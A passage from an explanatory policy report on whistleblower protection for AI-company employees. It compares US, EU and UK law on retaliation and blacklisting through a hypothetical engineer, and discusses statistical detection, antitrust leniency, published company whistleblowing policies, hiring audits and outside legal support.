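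European law can even protect a whistleblower who goes to the press, for example if the danger is imminent or if she reported it through official channels and nobody acted in time.

These rights depend on how each country has written the directive into its own law. All member states had formally done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but the European Commission had found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in their protection against retaliation. The working relationship also has to fall under EU law. A researcher with a French contract at a Paris office could use these rules, but her colleague in San Francisco normally couldn't.

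### Britain protects applicants to hospitals

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law covers Lindqvist's warning because the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if the danger isn't illegal.

The courts have extended this protection beyond the original job, but not to job applications. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed a worker to sue her former employer for retaliation that took place after she left. In *BP v Elstone* (2010), an appeal tribunal held that a worker could bring a claim against his current employer over a report he had made in a previous job. A rival that hired Lindqvist would therefore be barred from retaliating against her over her earlier report from her first day at work.

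In England and Wales, an AI company can reject a job applicant because she blew the whistle at a previous employer. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused to extend whistleblower protection to external job applicants. The regulations on trade-union blacklists do cover applicants, but they don't help a whistleblower who wasn't involved with a union.

One important exception covers job applicants in the National Health Service. Since 2018 they have been able to bring a claim if an NHS employer rejects them because it thinks they have blown the whistle. Ministers acted after a 2015 review found that some NHS whistleblowers struggled to get work in the health service again. A nurse who falls out with one hospital may find that nearly all the others nearby belong to the same system. A DeepMind researcher with only a few possible employers is in a similar position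 but does not have this right.

### The same report under each law

The table shows how each law would apply to Lindqvist if she worked where it was in force.

| Law | Does it cover her warning? | Can she sue her old employer for blocking a new job? | Can she sue rivals that reject her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, sections 1102.5 and 98.6 | No, because no law was broken | No | No, though perhaps yes if she had reported a violation |
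| California, SB 53 | No, because people would direct the attack | No | No |
| California, sections 1050–1054 | It doesn't have to | Yes, if the employer misrepresented something | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU whistleblower directive | Probably, as a violation of the AI Act | Yes | Unclear |
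| Britain, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these laws clearly gives an engineer who blows the whistle a claim against her employer's three rivals. California law comes closest if she reported a violation, and European law comes closest if the rivals agreed not to hire her.

### Should the law bind the next employer?

The strongest reason to extend the law is that a claim against the old employer may be worth very little. Lindqvist resigned, so she has no dismissal to challenge unless she can show that the company drove her out. She lost the chance to do the same work elsewhere, and colleagues who fear the same loss may keep quiet whatever rights they have against their current employer.

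Barring companies from rejecting applicants for past whistleblowing wouldn't be a radical change. Discrimination laws in the United States and Britain already forbid companies to reject applicants because of their race or religion, and companies have learned to hire under those rules.

Employers reject most applicants for ordinary reasons. If 200 people apply for one job, a whistleblower with an average application has a 99.5 per cent chance of rejection anyway. Under a presumption of retaliation like Europe's, the company might still have to justify that decision in court. A weak candidate could also file a report partly to gain an advantage. A fairer rule would require the applicant to show first that the company knew about her report and that the report contributed to the rejection. The company would then have to prove that it would have rejected her anyway.

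Companies also worry about their secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the federal bill but accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. That risk is a good reason to protect only reports made through proper channels, as the bill does, but it doesn't justify letting a rival punish someone who used them.

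Lindqvist may still face a legal risk if her report contains trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but LawAI notes that this applies only when they report a suspected violation of law. She reported a danger that broke no law, so her old employer could threaten to sue her over any secrets in her report, which might also deter rivals from hiring her.

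Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would extend protection to reports that a company has broken its own internal safety rules. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill could leave out evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models. Covering both seems sensible, since a broken safety rule is easier to prove than a danger and outside evaluators may be the first to notice a problem. Companies might respond to Luskin's proposal by writing fewer internal rules, so it would work best alongside a law that requires some.

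Protecting job applicants would take very little drafting. California could add SB 53's chapter to the list in section 98.6 and make clear that the protection applies to reports about a previous employer. Congress could define an employer to include any company to which a covered individual applies for work. Compensation for lost pay would usually be a better remedy than an order to hire the applicant, because few people would do well under managers forced by a court to hire them.

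## How could a blacklist be detected or prevented?

A few rejections prove very little, so exposing a blacklist normally depends on an insider or on the companies' own records.

### What five rejections can prove

Suppose 30 per cent of qualified applicants for research jobs at frontier AI companies get an offer. This rate is only an illustration. Each applicant has a 70 per cent chance of rejection, so if the decisions are independent, the chance that a whole group fails is:

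- for five applicants, 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent
- for ten applicants, 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

Bad luck could easily explain five rejected dissenters and would less easily explain ten, but this depends heavily on the share of qualified applicants who get offers. If that share is only 10 per cent, ten rejections in a row would happen by chance 35 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

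Real hiring decisions are also related to one another. If the companies all froze hiring one month in five and made offers to 37.5 per cent of applicants in the other months, the average offer rate would still be 30 per cent. But the chance that ten dissenters who applied in the same month would all fail would rise from 3 per cent to about 21 per cent.

Dissenters may have other things in common that put employers off. Many work on safety and would struggle to find jobs if the companies cut safety roles. Some left after a quarrel and can't offer a reference from their last manager. A fair test for blacklisting would compare dissenters with applicants who have the same speciality and experience and a similar gap in employment.

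People who never apply also distort the figures. If dissenters apply only when a friend at the company encourages them, their success rate may look normal even though most other dissenters have given up.

Anyone who looks for a suspicious pattern will probably find one. With 20 separate groups of five ordinary applicants, there is about a 97 per cent chance that all five applicants in at least one group will fail.

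Even when figures rule out bad luck, they can't show whether employers agreed to refuse someone or each decided independently, so proof of an agreement would probably have to come from a message or a witness.

### Insiders with a reason to talk

Recruiters and personnel staff knew about the Silicon Valley do-not-call lists and the British card index. US antitrust law gives people like them some encouragement to report what they know.

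The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* describes a policy under which the first company or individual to report its own part in a cartel can avoid prosecution. A company that confesses second doesn't get the same protection, so each member of a cartel has to worry that another will report first. Individuals can also apply without their employer. The department's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* requires them to report something the department did not already know about, and to do so before it opens an investigation. A recruiter who followed instructions might qualify, but an executive who started the scheme would not.

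Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* explains that a company can lose its chance of the strongest form of leniency if an employee reports first, which gives companies a reason to report quickly.

How much this threatens a blacklist depends on how willing insiders are to report it. Suppose two people at each of five companies know about a blacklist, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within five years is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If each has only a 0.2 per cent chance, it falls to about 10 per cent. The British blacklist lasted 16 years with insiders at dozens of firms, so the lower figure may be more realistic, though nobody offered those insiders a reward.

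The Justice Department now pays people who report antitrust crimes, under a programme it announced with the US Postal Service in July 2025. The first award, of $1 million, went to someone whose information led to a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online auctions of used cars, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). An official said the programme had brought in a "frenzy" of new reports. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the department that runs the programme, and it is unclear how many of the reports concern hiring.

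An informant who reported an unwritten agreement not to hire Nora Lindqvist, the hypothetical engineer, would probably get no reward, because the reward depends on a criminal case and prosecutors seldom treat boycotts as crimes. A company might also gain little by confessing to a blacklist of one person, because the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) offers corporate leniency specifically for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation.

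The crime must also harm the Postal Service's property or revenue, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that in the car auction case, it was enough that documents about the scheme had gone through the mail. Executives who blacklist an engineer by phone are unlikely to create even that link to the Postal Service. An informant would have a better chance of a reward if the companies had also agreed to fix pay or not to poach each other's staff.

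A third measure, the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, became law in December 2020. It protects employees who report to the federal government or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is a criminal antitrust violation. It does not cover purely civil violations, so a recruiter who reported the blacklist would have to show that they reasonably believed it was a crime. The law would protect the recruiter's job but would not help Lindqvist get hired.

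Leniency, rewards and this law can help expose an agreement, including one that a powerful company forced on a weaker company. They don't help when each company decides on its own not to hire someone. Leniency also lets one guilty company escape prosecution, and a large reward may tempt an employee to bypass a compliance department that could have ended the scheme sooner.

The Justice Department could make these measures more useful by stating that it may prosecute an agreement to blacklist a named worker, and that leniency would cover it. Removing the postal requirement would probably take an act of Congress, because the reward programme relies on the Postal Service's authority to pay informants.

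### What the companies have published

Companies can promise not to retaliate, and publishing the promise lets outsiders examine it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, reviewed nine AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its policy, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

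| Company | Published a policy? | Average score | Score for letting safety reports override secrecy and non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google | No | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | No | 0.5 each | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | 0 | 0 |

A low score may mean that a company is secretive rather than that its policy is bad, because reviewers gave zero wherever they had no information. Google scored well partly because of what it told the reviewers privately, which outsiders can't check.

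All nine companies scored zero on measuring how well their reporting systems work, on independent certification, and on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Long-term monitoring matters most for blacklisting, because an engineer who reports a danger in January may not look for another job until the following year. OpenAI's policy says only that the company may check on the person 30 to 45 days after an investigation into certain kinds of complaint.

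OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns policy from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no binding language to make the promises enforceable, no way to appeal, no published results, and little detail on how independent the compliance team is from executives and lawyers.

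The policy's text also doesn't clearly cover blacklisting. OpenAI (2026) defines retaliation as "any adverse action" against someone for raising a concern, but its examples, such as demotion and isolation, all involve current employees. It mentions former employees and job applicants only in an appendix for the European Union. It is unclear whether the policy would apply if an OpenAI manager in San Francisco phoned a rival to warn it about Lindqvist after she had left.

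OpenAI could address blacklisting with two one-sentence rules. The first would forbid managers from discouraging another employer from hiring someone who had raised a concern. The second would forbid recruiters from rejecting an applicant for having raised one elsewhere, which would cover refusals made without any agreement between employers. Both rules would be easy to adopt, but they would achieve very little if nobody could enforce them.

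Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, and leaves other misconduct to internal policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance through monitoring and outside reviews, but said that regular reports on how staff used the system would be a stronger sign of seriousness.

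Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so AI companies could too. The figures might include how many people made reports, how many stayed anonymous and how many later complained of retaliation. The number of those people still employed two years later would be more revealing. But with only three or four reports a year, such details could identify people, and a company with no complaints of retaliation may have frightened its employees into silence.

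When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

There is little evidence yet that a published policy protects anyone. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers nine months after expanding its policy. OpenAI says they broke its rules, in which case the policy may have worked as intended, but if it dismissed them for speaking up, the policy failed to protect them in its first prominent public case.

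### Hiring records and outside audits

Limits on non-disparagement clauses let rejected applicants compare their experiences publicly, though they can't make a company hire anyone. An emergency arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. The Future of Life Institute reports that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Private arbitration can also hide a pattern of retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal whistleblower proposals would stop employers from requiring workers to agree to arbitration in advance. Limiting non-disparagement clauses helps expose blacklists, but it may also make independent refusals more common, because other companies can more easily identify and reject critics who are free to speak.

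Better hiring records could help detect and prevent a blacklist. Interviewers could score candidates before anyone looked up their public statements, and recruiters could log every contact with a former employer and record the reason for any rejection. If a candidate passed every interview and an executive then overruled the team after a phone call with a former employer, the records would show it. Scoring candidates first would also make it harder for one nervous manager to reject someone without explanation.

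California already requires employers to keep job applications for four years, so storing the reasons for rejections should not be much of an obstacle. Getting recruiters to write anything more informative than "not the right fit" would be harder. Company lawyers may prefer vague reasons because a court could order the company to hand over the records. A file describing an applicant's past criticism could also start a blacklist if anyone shared it.

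Companies should not discuss individual employees at joint safety meetings, and each meeting should have a written agenda, a lawyer present and minutes. This would cost almost nothing and would remove one opportunity to agree on a blacklist or to pressure a smaller company into joining one. But it would not cover private emails and calls, which is how the Silicon Valley executives made their deals, and the compliance measures Google accepted in 2010 have expired.

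An outside auditor could combine hiring data from several companies, which rejected applicants can't do. Suppose 40 known critics each apply for a job and only 4 get offers. At a normal offer rate of 30 per cent, about 12 should have succeeded, and a result this low would occur by chance about once in 400 times. If the auditor had matched the critics with similar applicants, this would be strong evidence that the companies were treating critics differently. Forty applications from ten critics, each applying to four companies, would be weaker evidence because one person's four results are related.

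The auditor would still need access to messages and call logs to tell an agreement from independent refusals. The auditor would also have to make a list of critics for the comparison and keep it from the companies.

No company in the Future of Life Institute's review had independent certification even of its whistleblowing system. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but Koch points out that companies share only what they want under a voluntary system. There is no sign that these audits will cover hiring. A company that wanted to prove it doesn't reject critics could volunteer for a hiring audit. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and the loss of privacy for applicants.

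### Help from outside the companies

A dissenter can make a serious mistake about their reporting rights before any company retaliates. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a survey in which one AI employee said they hadn't known of any government reporting channels and believed that using one would break their confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's current policy says that staff may always report to an outside authority without telling the company. A lawyer could correct this kind of misunderstanding in one conversation.

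Lawyers can also advise on whether to report inside the company first. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator showing that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, but that people who reported internally made up 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so the real difference in risk could be much smaller than the roughly sixfold one they would imply for a single group. Some difference is still plausible, because an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it can't identify.

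AIWI connects AI employees with lawyers who work for free, and its Third Opinion service lets them question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Psst, a non-profit that supports tech whistleblowers, lets workers store information in an encrypted online "safe" and looks for others with similar concerns. Wilson and colleagues, some of whom work for these groups, argue that whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing were easier to dismiss because they didn't know about each other. Five engineers who each suspected a blacklist would also be easier to dismiss separately, but matching their accounts could reveal that the same executive had phoned all five prospective employers.

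Free legal help has already been useful in AI. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter without charge, according to AIWI. But a lawyer can't force a company to hire someone it has lawfully rejected, and a small non-profit could struggle if dozens of people needed help at once.

Financial support matters because official remedies can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues report that a federal investigation into a complaint by Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years, and that another three passed before lawyers took his testimony. AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. A grant can pay for a lawyer or a few months' rent, however companies have shut the person out, but replacing a senior researcher's salary for seven years would take a very large fund. There is little public evidence of how many people such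 grants have helped. A company could also try to discredit a critic by pointing to who funded them.

Jobs outside the frontier AI companies offer more lasting protection. Suppose again that there is a 66 per cent chance that all four rival companies reject Lindqvist. If she also applies to a model evaluator, a university and a government institute, and each has an even chance of hiring her, the chance that she gets no offer falls to about 8 per cent. The protection would be the same whether the rival companies rejected her because of an agreement, pressure from one company or their own independent judgments, as long as the other employers made their own decisions.

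Such a job can also lead back to a frontier AI company, as it did for Daniel Ziegler, who joined Anthropic after working at two non-profits. But these employers pay less, and evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation. Long-term funding from governments or independent donors would help if it didn't depend on the goodwill of the companies being evaluated. It would keep experienced critics in the field, but it couldn't replace the access to internal information they had as employees.
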